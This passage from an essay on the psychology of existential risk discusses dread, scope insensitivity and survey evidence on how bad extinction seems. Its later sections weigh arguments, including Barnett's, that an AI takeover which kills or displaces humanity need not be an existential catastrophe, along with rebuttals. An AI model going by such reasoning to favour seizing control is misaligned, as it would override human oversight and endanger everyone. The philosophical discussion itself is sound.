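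In their first four experiments, participants read that a disaster would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town within a week, and rated their fear from 0 to 10. The disaster was an unknown disease, a release of poisonous fumes from a factory, or an earthquake. Each person saw only one death toll. Among 83 Spanish students who read about the disease, fear was 1.4 points higher for 100 deaths than for 10, but practically the same for 1,000 as for 100. The other three experiments produced the same pattern.

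The next two experiments reversed the question and asked Americans how many deaths it would take to make them feel each of five levels of fear. The median answer for the highest level was 100 in both experiments. In one, participants also counted the people in their social circles, and the median was 77.

Galesic and Garcia-Retamero tested whether fear levels off because 100 and 1,000 feel like similar numbers. They asked some people to rate the size of the bare numbers, and others how upset they would be to lose 10, 100 or 1,000 euros. Both sets of ratings kept rising up to 1,000, while fear of the disease again levelled off at 100 deaths. In the last experiment, they asked 90 students in Berlin about a disease that was killing people in Germany, German tourists in Egypt, or Egyptians in Egypt. Fear rose between 10 and 100 deaths only when the victims were people in Germany. For the other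 two groups of victims, the death toll made no significant difference.

Galesic and Garcia-Retamero offer an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history, people lived in bands of 20 to 50, and several neighbouring bands made up a community of 100 to 200. There was only about one person per ten square miles, so someone who lost her community might have been alone for days or longer, with nobody to help her hunt, recover from an injury or watch for predators. People who especially feared dangers that could wipe out the whole group might have done more to prevent them, and so been more likely to survive. Once the group was gone, further deaths among strangers would have made little difference to a person's chances of survival.

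They also consider other explanations:

- A group of 100 to 150 may be the largest that comes to mind easily. They doubt this, because modern people see crowds all the time.
- Participants may have imagined losing the particular people they love. In that case those with larger circles should have needed more deaths to reach maximum fear, but the correlation was only 0.11 and not significant.
- People may become less sensitive to each extra death as the total grows, which psychologists call psychophysical numbing. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero think numbing applies to compassion for distant strangers, whereas their own results concern a threat to one's own community.
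- Fear may have hit the top of the scale. But average fear of a disaster killing 100 people never exceeded 8 out of 10.

The levelling-off is more convincing than the evolutionary explanation for it. The weak correlation with the size of people's own circles counts against that explanation too. So does the lack of any reliable difference by town size, since a hundred deaths could wipe out most of a village but would probably leave your circle untouched in a city of a million. A hundred is also the sort of round number people give when asked for a large one.

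Some of the experiments were also small. The one about factory fumes had 30 participants, or about ten for each death toll. The standard error on the comparison between 100 and 1,000 deaths was about one point, so a real increase of a point or more could easily have gone unnoticed. The experiment with 138 Spanish students is better evidence. Fear was 0.3 points lower for 1,000 deaths than for 100, with a standard error of 0.32, so an increase as large as the 1.2-point rise from 10 to 100 deaths is very unlikely.

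Probability neglect may be part of the explanation. In a town of 20,000, a disease that kills 100 people gives each resident a 0.5% chance of dying, and one that kills 1,000 gives each a 5% chance. The second disease is ten times as dangerous to each resident, yet these results suggest that residents would be no more afraid of it.

If dread levels off at a few hundred deaths, people cannot use it to rank the largest disasters. An explosion that destroys a neighbourhood, a pandemic that kills a billion people and the extinction of humanity would all feel about equally dreadful. This extrapolates well beyond the data, because no scenario involved more than 1,000 deaths. Fear might start to climb again when a disaster is so large that nobody could hope to escape it. But the social-circle account would still predict little difference in dread between a war that kills 99% of humanity and one that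 kills everybody, because almost everyone you know dies in either case. Yet the survival of that last 1% could matter more for humanity's future than the loss of the other 99%.

### Six outcomes compared

The table shows which outcomes someone would likely call existential if she judged them by how much she dreaded them, and which would count under the definition based on losing most of the value of humanity's future. The dread ratings are inferred from the questions on the psychometric scales, not taken from survey results.

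| Outcome | Likely dread | Existential? | Dread as a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane crash | High | No | False alarm |
| Reactor accident | Very high | No | False alarm |
| Impact of a very large asteroid | Very high | Yes, if civilisation never recovers | Correct |
| Permanent world dictatorship | Mixed | Yes, if it forecloses a much better future | Probable miss |
| Gradual loss of human influence to AI | Low | Yes, if it is irreversible and the result is far worse | Miss |
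| Permanent stagnation | Very low | Yes, if the future could have been far better | Miss |

A plane crash has nearly all the features that cause dread. Many people die at once, and the passengers can do nothing about it. A reactor accident also involves invisible radiation and a danger that people living nearby may never have agreed to. It can ruin a region, but it is hard to see how one accident could end civilisation. People may still have good reasons to want safer reactors.

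People's dread of a large asteroid fits the danger, though partly by luck. They might dread an asteroid that flattened one city just as much, because it would also be sudden, deadly and beyond its victims' control, even though it would kill far fewer people.

The dictatorship is a harder case because its subjects would have no control and would not have consented, but it need not kill many people. If control and consent form a separate factor, as they did for half the risks in *Public health crisis as a stress test*, the dictatorship could score very high on that factor and low on dread. People can still fear political harms that kill nobody. In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), 69.1% of Americans were afraid or very afraid of corrupt government officials, more than feared anything else on the list. But a dictatorship is only existential if it is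 permanent, or close to it, and people living under a regime that will never fall might find it identical to, and no worse than, one that will fall in 40 years.

Human influence could fade without a single frightening event. Companies and governments might hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems decide better, until people could no longer regain control. Each step would be voluntary, and most would be convenient. People tend to judge things they like as less risky (the affect heuristic), so the convenience should make the whole process seem safer. Stagnation is even easier to overlook, because life goes on as it is now.

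These misses come partly from how the risks were measured. One of the nine scales that Hussain and colleagues used measures whether death from the risk is immediate or delayed, and another measures whether the risk kills people one at a time or in large numbers. Neither scale makes much sense for stagnation, and none of the nine measures whether the damage is permanent. A survey built from these scales could therefore understate how much people dread a permanent loss that kills nobody.

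People's fears may reflect how likely an outcome is as well as how bad it would be. Chapman University found that 58.9% of Americans were afraid of people they love becoming seriously ill, and 53.7% were afraid of Russia using nuclear weapons. That ordering makes sense if people are considering probability, since most of us will see someone we love fall seriously ill. So we can't tell from a list of fears which outcomes people believe would be worse, let alone which would be existential.

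### Where AI falls on the two factors

The psychometric view predicts that AI will worry people. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI and road safety, describes AI as typically very novel and perceived as hard to control. Both qualities tend to make a hazard seem riskier.

In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, to rate seven digital hazards on seven-point scales. Generative AI scored highest on the unknown factor, averaging 4.50, followed by sharing information on social media at 3.56. It came fourth on dread, at 4.39, behind malware, identity theft and the theft of passwords and other credentials. Yet the workers rated its overall risk at 3.94, higher only than that of browsing the internet.

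Workers who found AI more dreadful also tended to rate it as riskier, with a correlation of 0.47, but how unknown they found it was essentially unrelated to how risky they thought it was (−0.05). We can learn little about existential risk from these ratings, however, because the survey defined generative AI as software that produces text, images or video and gave ChatGPT as an example. People were therefore rating a tool that many of them may have used. Someone could consistently think ChatGPT less risky than malware and still dread a future system that nobody can switch off.

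American surveys that name specific harms find more fear. According to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026), AI entered the top ten in Chapman University's survey for the first time in 2026. Harm from AI to the political process ranked third, just behind another world war, and harm to the economy ranked seventh. Neither involves sudden mass death, the core of the dread factor, so people can worry about slow damage to institutions when a survey describes it to them. Heavy users of AI worried less about it. They may understand the risk better, or they may be judging it by their pleasant experience with AI. Worried people may also avoid using AI.

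### What dread may get right

Calling dread a bias assumes that a correct measure of risk ignores dread. *High impact low probability events*, a review of research on rare disasters, disputes the common view that lay people are irrational about risk. It argues that technical experts focus on the expected number of deaths, while the public also considers whether a hazard could cause a catastrophe, whether anyone can control it and whether it threatens future generations.

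The features of a risk that provoke dread can be good reasons for concern. A rock climber chooses to risk her life, but a family living downstream of a badly built dam does not, and it seems reasonable to object more strongly to the dam even if the chance of death is the same. Lack of control can matter because mistakes are worse when nobody can correct them. Irreversibility is part of the definition of an existential catastrophe. Someone might dread advanced AI because a few companies could impose an irreversible change on everyone without asking. A count of expected deaths would leave out these reasons for concern.

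The argument is strongest as a case for which risks to prioritize. If governments should give extra weight to risks that people have not consented to, dread may point to dangers that deserve more effort than their death tolls suggest. But consent does not affect how likely a disaster is or determine whether it would be existential. If everyone on Earth voted for a course that ended in permanent stagnation, the loss of value could be as great as if no one had consented.

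Dread is also a poor guide to whether society can control a risk. Hussain and colleagues asked whether a risk was controllable for the individual exposed to it. An airline passenger cannot control the plane, but society can redesign it or ground the fleet after an accident. In a gradual handover to AI, by contrast, each person could remain free to stop using the systems while humanity as a whole loses the ability to change course.

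Someone who wants to defend a feeling of dread can name the feature of the risk that justifies it and check whether the dread varies with that feature. If she says she dreads reactors because their neighbours never agreed to them, she should be calmer about a reactor that its neighbours voted for, and about as worried by an equally dangerous dam built without its neighbours' consent as by a reactor built without it. If the word "radiation" brings on the same dread whether or not the neighbours agreed, lack of consent was not the reason. If she dreads a catastrophe because it is irreversible, and has already counted irreversibility in working out how much value it would destroy, giving it extra weight for how dreadful it feels counts irreversibility twice.

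## How bad extinction seems compared with other disasters

Dread is a poor guide to how much worse it would be to lose everyone than to lose nearly everyone. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Each is clearly worse than the one before, and Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between peace and the 99% war or between the 99% war and the 100% war.

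Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. In a world of eight billion, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion people, and the total war would kill 80 million more. By deaths alone, the difference between peace and the 99% war is 99 times as large as the difference between the two wars. Parfit expected most people to consider the first difference greater, but he thought the second was "very much greater". Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion. If that whole history were a day, everything so far would fill less than a second. The survivors of the 99% war could still go on to live out the rest of that history.

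Parfit thought that people with very different values could agree with him. Utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and nearly all of it would be in the future. Others care little about total happiness but value science, art and progress towards a just world, and the greatest achievements in these areas are probably still to come. McMahan (1986) objected to judging nuclear deterrence by whether it is better to be "red or dead", partly because that question leaves out future generations.

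### Testing Parfit's prediction

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested Parfit's prediction about most people in samples totalling 2,507 members of the British and American public and Oxford students. In a preliminary study of 183 Americans, 78% called human extinction bad. Participants felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent it (6.0 on a seven-point scale) and thought it somewhat more important to fund this work than areas such as education and health care.

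For the main experiment, the researchers replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because "peace" has pleasant associations. They left the kind of catastrophe unspecified and lowered the smaller death toll from 99% to 80%, so that recovery would seem plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and those who gave the expected order then said which gap was greater. The researchers counted anyone who chose the second gap as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

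The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe killed nobody but left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children. In a third, the disaster was the original one, but the researchers reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, explaining that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people but that extinction would leave no future. In the last, humanity would live for a very long time without war, crime or depression if it survived.

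| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

*Share of those giving the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad, from Schubert and colleagues.*

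Parfit was right about what most people think. The percentages exclude people who ranked the outcomes in some other order, and the size of that group varied between versions of the question. Including them doesn't change the pattern. In the British sample, the figures become 19% for the original question, 39% for the reminder and 67% for utopia.

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate victims. They expected participants to feel less for a dying zebra than for a dying person, and less about infertility than about death, and so to think more about the fate of the species. The British results fit this well, but in the American sample the increase for sterilisation fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). The zebra result may also have arisen because people are used to thinking about wild animals as species that might disappear, but rarely think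 about humans that way.

The utopia version produced the largest effect, but it changed several things at once. It described a wonderful future, guaranteed humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe, and stressed that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. In his talk *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism* (2018), Schubert said it "hammered home" the difference between the outcomes. He suspected that many people care little about extinction because they are pessimistic about the future. He found this encouraging because he thought information could change pessimism more easily than a deep moral conviction. In an early pilot, people had expected the future to be slightly worse than the present, but the 183 Americans in the published study expected it to be slightly better, so pessimism can't be the whole explanation. Still, those who expected a better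 future also tended to think extinction was worse (a correlation of 0.51).

Beliefs about recovery matter too. Let N be the badness of killing everyone alive, F the badness of losing humanity's future, and q the chance that humanity recovers after losing 80% of its people. If it doesn't recover, suppose that the whole future is lost. The two gaps are then:

- No catastrophe to 80% dead: 0.8N + (1 − q)F
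- 80% dead to everyone dead: 0.2N + qF

The second gap is bigger only if (2q − 1)F is greater than 0.6N. If recovery is certain, losing the future must be worse than killing 60% of the people alive for the second gap to be bigger. But if the chance of recovery is 50% or less, the first gap is bigger no matter how valuable the future is, because the smaller catastrophe already destroys at least half of the future's expected value. A participant who cared a great deal about future generations but doubted that civilisation could recover would therefore judge the first gap to be bigger, as would someone who had never thought about future generations.

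People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures the tendency to resist one's first answer, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The published odds ratios are 1.6 for the British sample and 1.2 for the American sample. The British figure may be a misprint for 1.16, since its coefficient is smaller than the American coefficient. Either way, the link shows only that more reflective people are more likely to give Parfit's answer. They may be better at noticing a consequence that the question leaves unstated, or they may hold different values.

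The 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause came from an effective altruism newsletter and related social media groups. Most of them found extinction uniquely bad without being told how good the future would be. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgement may motivate people to work on existential risk. People could also learn to judge extinction this way after joining effective altruism groups, where Parfit's argument is well known. Or the participants may have assumed a long and happy future, which would itself be a bias if the evidence doesn't support it.

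### Numbness to large numbers

Someone who counted only deaths, and counted them all equally, would already choose the first gap. But people don't seem to count every death equally. Psychologists use the term "scope insensitivity" for concern that fails to grow with the number of lives or the amount of value at stake.

In the best-known example, which Yudkowsky describes in his chapter, researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay for nets to stop birds from drowning in oil ponds. On average, the groups would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The same thing happens with human lives. When researchers told people that the risk of death from chlorinated drinking water was 600 times higher, the amount they would pay to remove it only quadrupled, from $3.78 to $15.23.

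Daniel Kahneman and colleagues suggested that the bird result arises because people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and pay according to how the picture makes them feel. Others have proposed that people pay for the satisfaction of doing a good deed, or that they have a fixed amount in mind for "the environment" and offer that amount whatever they are asked.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used "psychic numbing" to describe people's loss of feeling after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. This numbing can be useful, because rescuers who felt every death could not do their work. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) ran experiments on psychophysical numbing, which can occur without trauma. They thought that saving a fixed number of lives might seem less valuable when more people are in danger, just as a candle makes a visible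 difference in a dark room but not in a bright one.

In one experiment, students considered sending a plane with water-purification equipment to Rwandan refugees. The equipment would keep about 1,500 people alive each day wherever it went. On a scale from 0 to 8, students rated the benefit at 6.46 for camps of 11,000 people but only 4.54 for camps of 250,000. In another experiment, students imagined running a medical charity and said how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. Most demanded more when the disease was more common, and their median was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. But when the students saw the results of three treatments side by side, most favoured the ones that saved more lives, so much of the numbing seems to come from judging each disaster on its own.

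Attempts to replicate these findings have had mixed results. *Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of the original experiments with 4,799 people. The plane experiment replicated twice. The other experiment asked about saving 4,500 refugees from a small or a large camp. In all three replications of it, people preferred to help in the larger camp, which is the opposite of numbing.

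Slovic (2024) argues in *Valuing life* that concern can even fall as the number of victims rises. He cites an Israeli experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov in which people donated more to treat one sick child than to treat eight. Slovic's claim is less secure. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated an experiment by Kogut and Ritov with 2,003 Americans. They did not find the special generosity towards a single identified victim, according to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*, an entry in a database of replications.

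The newest evidence comes from a small study, *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* (Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler, 2026), which asked 25 people in Britain to imagine that they were ministers who could spend up to £100,000 on each of several flood-protection projects. On average, they gave £13,175 to save one person in Britain and £2,972 per person to save five, so the total for five was only about 13% higher than for one. To save more than 10,000 people, they gave about £7 per person. The spending limit partly explains the £7 figure, but very few participants reached the limit for the smaller groups.

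The same people also read headlines in a brain scanner. As the number of British people in danger rose, activity fell in several brain regions, including some that earlier research had linked to thinking about other people, and rose in none. When participants stood to lose lottery credits, activity rose with the size of the possible loss. However, brain activity isn't a moral judgement, and these participants allocated more money in total to larger groups.

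Slovic contrasts these patterns with two ways in which people arguably *should* value lives. If every life counts equally, the value of saving lives rises in proportion to the number saved. If a group is close to extinction, the value should rise more steeply than that, because the group's whole future depends on the last survivors. People's feelings seem to follow the opposite pattern, with each additional death adding less. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite a study in which the perceived size of a war grew roughly with the number of deaths raised to the power of 0.32. If that held for all of humanity, killing 80% of people would feel about 93% as bad as killing everyone.

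Numbness to the number of *future* people could matter far more. One estimate by Nick Bostrom, which he considers conservative, is that at least 10^16 people could live in the future, more than a million times as many as are alive today. But these experiments all concerned animals or people who already exist and might die, so they don't show how people respond to lives that never begin.

Numbness might also affect war planners. Slovic writes that the expected death toll of the United States' nuclear war plan rose from about 15 million in 1955 to more than 200 million in 1961, as hydrogen bombs replaced atomic bombs. According to the former planner Daniel Ellsberg, nobody had judged the extra deaths necessary. The new bombs were cheaper and more powerful, and the military aimed them at the same targets. Slovic sees this as numbing, although military routine could have produced the same result.

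Yudkowsky thought that disasters far beyond anything in history, such as extinction, seem to trigger a "different mode of thinking", which is a stranger effect than numbness. People who would never hurt a child will hear about a threat to the whole species and say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive.

### How likely extinction would have to be

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in the United States and one in China. In the three that asked whether it would be good or bad if humanity went extinct within a century, 66 to 70% of participants said bad, 7 to 9% said good, and 21 to 27% said neither.

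Participants did take the future into account. Their most strongly endorsed reasons for thinking extinction bad were that it would destroy all human progress, that people have a duty to protect future generations, and that it would cause pain to those who died. Of the Americans who were asked whether humanity could do something to reduce the risk and answered, 92% said it could, at least slightly.

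The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%, though such estimates depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. The researchers asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should become the highest priority of governments and society. The median answers were 30% in the United States and 40% in China. About 71% of the American and 64% of the Chinese participants gave a threshold higher than their own estimate of the risk.

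These answers fit poorly with others from the same people. In the first American study, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority. But 71% gave figures implying that extinction wasn't likely enough to deserve that priority, so at least a third of the sample must have contradicted themselves. It is easy to agree with a statement about saving humanity when you don't have to weigh it against other uses of the money. In a later study, 251 Americans ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. Opinions varied more about extinction than about any other issue, with many people ranking it close to the top or the bottom.

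Researchers tried to change these priorities in two experiments. In the first, half of the 1,000 American participants began by considering a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. They said how likely it would have to be to become society's top priority, then answered the same question about extinction. Answering the city question first lowered the median probability required for extinction from 20% to 9.5%.

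That is still far too high if only the number of deaths matters. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city. Someone who would make saving the city the top priority at a 40% risk should, by that standard, do the same for humanity at a 0.005% risk.

Participants then chose how to divide limited resources between extinction and five current problems, on a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise the current problem) to +3 (strongly prioritise extinction). The city question had lowered people's threshold, but it made no significant difference to these choices, with averages of 0.64 for those who had answered it and 0.54 for those who had not.

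In the second experiment, some of the 568 participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do, and 85% of them got at least two of three practice problems right. But the trained participants gave extinction no more priority than untrained participants did, and they required almost the same probability before putting it first (20% compared with 22%). The training did lower their median estimate of the risk, from 12% to 5%. As a result, more of them thought that extinction was too unlikely to come first.

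An older experiment on charity also found that explaining a bias didn't have the intended effect. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) taught participants that donors give more to identifiable victims than to statistical ones. The participants then gave less to identifiable victims and no more to statistical ones. But a large replication found no sign of the original preference for identifiable victims, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, so the experiment is weak support.

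Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their own data leave some room for doubt. The control group in the first experiment averaged 0.54, while untrained participants in the second averaged −0.68 on the same scale. That difference is about twelve times the effect of the city question. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different samples, but the order of the questions might explain some of the difference. People in the second experiment had just estimated the probability of extinction, while those in the first did so only at the end.

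### Error or different values

Someone who holds the person-affecting view that people who never exist lose nothing would still choose Parfit's first gap, between peace and a war that kills 99% of people, as the greater one after long reflection. That choice follows from their moral view, not from overlooking future generations or failing to grasp a large number. Many members of the public may partly agree with this view. When Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 out of 7, close to the midpoint.

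The case against Tom starts from examples in which future people clearly matter. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit imagines a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste. Two centuries later, the tank leaks and kills thousands of people. None of them had been born when he skipped the check, but that hardly seems to excuse him. Tom can accept this, because the same people would have been born whether or not the technician checked the tank. They will "exist anyway", so Tom's view counts them.

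Tom has more trouble with decisions that affect who is born. *Climate Change, War, and the Non-Identity Problem* explains that a major change in climate policy would alter people's daily lives, so different couples would meet and different children would be conceived. Suppose a government chooses a risky energy policy, and a century later an accident kills people who would never have existed under a safer one. If their lives were worth living until then, the policy wasn't worse for them. Tom therefore seems unable to say that anything bad happened, yet Parfit thinks there must be a moral objection to the policy.

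Misery is a further problem, because most people would think it bad to create someone whose whole life is agony, even though that person would not otherwise exist. Tom could count future misery but not future happiness, but then a wonderful future that contained a single wretched life would count as bad, and painless extinction would be better. Parfit found a similar difficulty in the view that extra happiness eventually stops adding value while extra misery always subtracts it. On that view, a large enough flourishing population would be worse than no population at all if one person in every ten billion had a life not worth living.

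These arguments don't prove that Tom is wrong. Parfit admitted that he had not found a theory that solved all these problems, and he called some of his own conclusions disturbing. In *Should Ethics Be Impersonal?*, Adams (1989) rejects Parfit's case for a more impersonal ethics and argues that some of the paradoxes about future people have solutions Parfit didn't consider. Anyone who calls Tom biased assumes an answer to a dispute that philosophers haven't settled.

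A person can also put extinction low on the list without sharing Tom's view. She may think that people who are ill or homeless today have the strongest claim to aid, and that society knows much better how to help them than how to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't closely examine this preference for relieving present suffering.

But extinction threatens people alive today too. Most participants imagined a catastrophe that would kill everyone, with great suffering. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, or about four million a year over a century, without counting anyone who would have been born later. Someone who believes the 5% estimate can't defend ranking extinction below law and order just by saying that present people come first. She would also have to think that efforts to reduce the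 risk would achieve very little, or that she owes people in need now something that expected deaths don't capture. The surveys weren't detailed enough to show how many people hold either view. People who write "5%" may also not believe it in the way they believe they might need a doctor.

The strongest evidence of error comes from people who contradicted themselves. Those who said that preventing extinction should be the top priority, then gave figures implying that it shouldn't, were wrong somewhere, whatever the right theory of ethics. The effect of the long-term reminder is harder to interpret. It contained little that participants couldn't have worked out themselves, yet it roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Some had probably not thought about the future until the researchers mentioned it. Others may have realised for the first time that humanity could recover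 from losing 80% of its people, or guessed which answer the researchers wanted. Half of the British participants still chose the first gap after the reminder, so failing to think about the future is a poor explanation for their answer.

Testing a reminder that emphasised suffering would help to settle whether these answers reflect people's settled values. Asked about such a version at a talk, Schubert said his team had not considered one. If asking people to picture the billions killed in the smaller catastrophe made even fewer of them find extinction uniquely bad, their answers would depend on which consideration the researchers had mentioned last. The 50% who agreed with Parfit after being given his side of the argument would then be no better a guide to people's settled values than the 23% who agreed without it.

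## Partiality to the human species and replacement by AI

In Parfit's worst war, everyone dies and leaves no successors. Suppose instead that AI systems kill everyone, or take permanent control of the world, and then carry on with science, art and the settlement of other planets. On the value-based definition, whether this is an existential catastrophe depends on the value of what the AIs go on to do.

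Many people would call an AI takeover an existential catastrophe without asking what the AIs' lives would be like. They may be showing species partiality, giving the survival of humans extra weight because they are human. Critics call this speciesism, by analogy with racism. Someone who claims to value all conscious beings impartially, but calls the takeover existential only because the victims are human, is biased by her own standard and overstates what would be lost. Someone who assumes without evidence that the AIs would live wonderful lives makes the opposite error.

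### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, thinks the first error is common among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them want to delay advanced AI. In the version of their case that Barnett attacks, a delay postpones progress by years or decades, while an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all future value, so even a small reduction in the risk is worth a long delay. His objection goes roughly as follows:

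1. On this reasoning, an existential catastrophe matters so much because of the future value it destroys.
2. A giant asteroid could destroy all of that value, because no civilisation would follow.
3. AIs that took over might build a civilisation across many galaxies, full of beings with good lives.
4. An impartial utilitarian counts those lives as fully as human ones, whatever the beings are made of.
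5. So a takeover need not destroy future value as the asteroid does, and people who treat the two alike are relying on something else, most likely a preference for the human species.

Barnett says it would be a moral disaster if human extinction killed everyone alive today. But if the people alive today are the reason for concern, he thinks we must also count those who would die during a delay and whom AI-driven medicine might have saved, which restores the self-interested case for developing AI quickly.

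He also accepts that someone could make a consistent utilitarian case for delay by arguing that AIs would not be conscious, that they would cause immense suffering, or that humans are more likely to create what utilitarians value. But he complains that people seldom make this case in detail. Many effective altruists favour functionalist theories of consciousness, which tie consciousness to what a system computes rather than what it is made of. On those theories, advanced AIs could well be conscious.

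Even if every premise is true, the argument doesn't show that a takeover would be acceptable, or that it wouldn't be existential. Premise 3 is only that AIs *might* create a valuable civilisation. A takeover might also preserve nothing of value, so we need some idea of the odds before deciding whether to call it existential.

Barnett offers two comparisons to make replacement by AI seem less alarming. Mass extinctions have happened many times without ending complex life, and every human generation dies and leaves the world to another. The past extinctions show that value can survive a replacement, but not that it would survive this one. The comparison with generations omits most of what makes that handover tolerable. Children don't normally kill their parents, who usually chose to have them, brought them up and passed on much of what they care about.

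### What the successors would be like

Greaves agrees with Barnett that replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. She thinks humans matter more than other species on Earth because they have an unusually high capacity for well-being and the intelligence to raise their standard of living and perhaps settle other planets. For replacement not to be a catastrophe, the successors would need those properties too, though they would not strictly have to be sentient if they created large numbers of other beings with good lives.

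We can put rough numbers on this, again scoring the future we now expect at 100 and immediate extinction at 0. Suppose you think there is a 60% chance that the AIs would be conscious and, if they are, a 50% chance that their civilisation would be as good as ours, and that it would otherwise be worthless. The expected score after a takeover is then 30, a loss of 70%. The takeover counts as existential if the threshold is a loss of half the expected value, but not if the threshold is 90%, the figure Greaves prefers.

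Barnett would say that these numbers leave out the chance that an AI civilisation would be better than ours. If the successful AI civilisation would be worth 400 instead of 100, the expected score is 120, and the takeover is an improvement. He argues that we know very little about the value of an AI civilisation, so we should suspend judgement instead of assuming it would be worse.

Critics doubt that our ignorance is so evenly balanced. We know that humans care about happiness, friendship and beauty at least some of the time, whereas an AI might care about none of these. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, suggest that even a superintelligence that wiped us out would be a "super-successor" of a sort, because humans had created and educated it. Alexandre Erler finds this unlikely in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, his commentary on their paper. In the standard scenarios,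 a powerful and typically unconscious system pursues a goal people gave it in a way they never intended, such as infecting everyone with cancer to speed up the search for a cure. Nobody designed such a system to have a good life or to care about others, so there is little reason to expect it would.

The takeover is also evidence of how the AI would treat others in its power. An AI that was willing to kill eight billion people for its own ends may treat other conscious AIs no better. This evidence is far from conclusive, since humans have conquered and enslaved one another and keep billions of animals in factory farms. The score of 100 for a human future already has to allow for the chance that our descendants behave badly. Still, it is fairly common for humans to care about the welfare of others, and we don't know whether any of the AIs that had seized power would.

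### A reason to wait

Uncertainty can justify caution even if Barnett is right that it is evenly balanced. Suppose an AI civilisation is equally likely to be worth 0 or 200, while a human one is certain to be worth 100. An AI takeover today then has an expected value of 100, so it seems to make no difference whether humans or AIs run the future.

But if humans stay in charge, they may find out which kind of civilisation the AIs would build. They could then hand over the world if that civilisation would score 200 and keep it if it would score 0. The expected score of waiting is half of 200 plus half of 100, or 150. Even if humanity has only a one in five chance of learning the truth and acting on it, the expected score of waiting is 110. A takeover can't be undone, so humans could not make this choice after one.

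This reasoning doesn't require a preference for humans. If AIs ran the world and were deciding whether to hand it to us, they would have the same reason to find out what we were like first. But it assumes that waiting is safe. A long delay could be a mistake if a nuclear war might end civilisation in the meantime, or if AI would save very large numbers of people.

Barnett's opponents tend to conflate whether a takeover would be very bad with whether it would be an existential catastrophe. In the example, a takeover would reduce the expected score from 150 to 100. This one-third loss is enormous and a good reason to prevent a takeover, but it is below both thresholds for an existential catastrophe.

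### Successors as a last resort

Lavazza and Vilaça don't want AI to replace a healthy humanity. They think humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should try to avoid extinction. But if a worsening climate or an incurable virus made extinction likely, they think we should prepare robots to preserve some of what was about to disappear. The threat would have to develop slowly, because a sudden nuclear war would leave no time to build more than a few robots.

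Lavazza and Vilaça model their robots on Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, whom a mother asks to learn to imitate her dying daughter. Each robot would study one person's voice, memories, tastes and attachments until it could take that person's place. The robots would probably not be conscious, but Lavazza and Vilaça argue that a world of them would keep part of its value, because they could treat one another well and might one day restart life from its chemical components.

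Erler asks how many of us would want extra years of life if we spent them unaware of anything, like sleepwalkers, even if we became brilliant writers or pianists. He also imagines a world full of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, that keep advancing science and culture with no conscious being to notice. He doubts that such a world would have much value. He thinks the proposal to replace humans with robots would be much stronger if the robots were conscious. If people could survive *as* the robots, he would call the result a "benign" extinction, in which the species disappears but the individuals don't.

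The proposal's best feature is that the robots might restart life, which would matter even if they had no value of their own. If conscious beings eventually evolved, the robots would meet Greaves's condition that the successors create others with good lives. This is unlikely, but even a small chance is worth something when the alternative is nothing. A successor with an expected score of 30 would be much worse than humanity at 100 but much better than extinction at 0, so people can support building one as a last resort and still resist a takeover.

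### Loyalty to one's own kind

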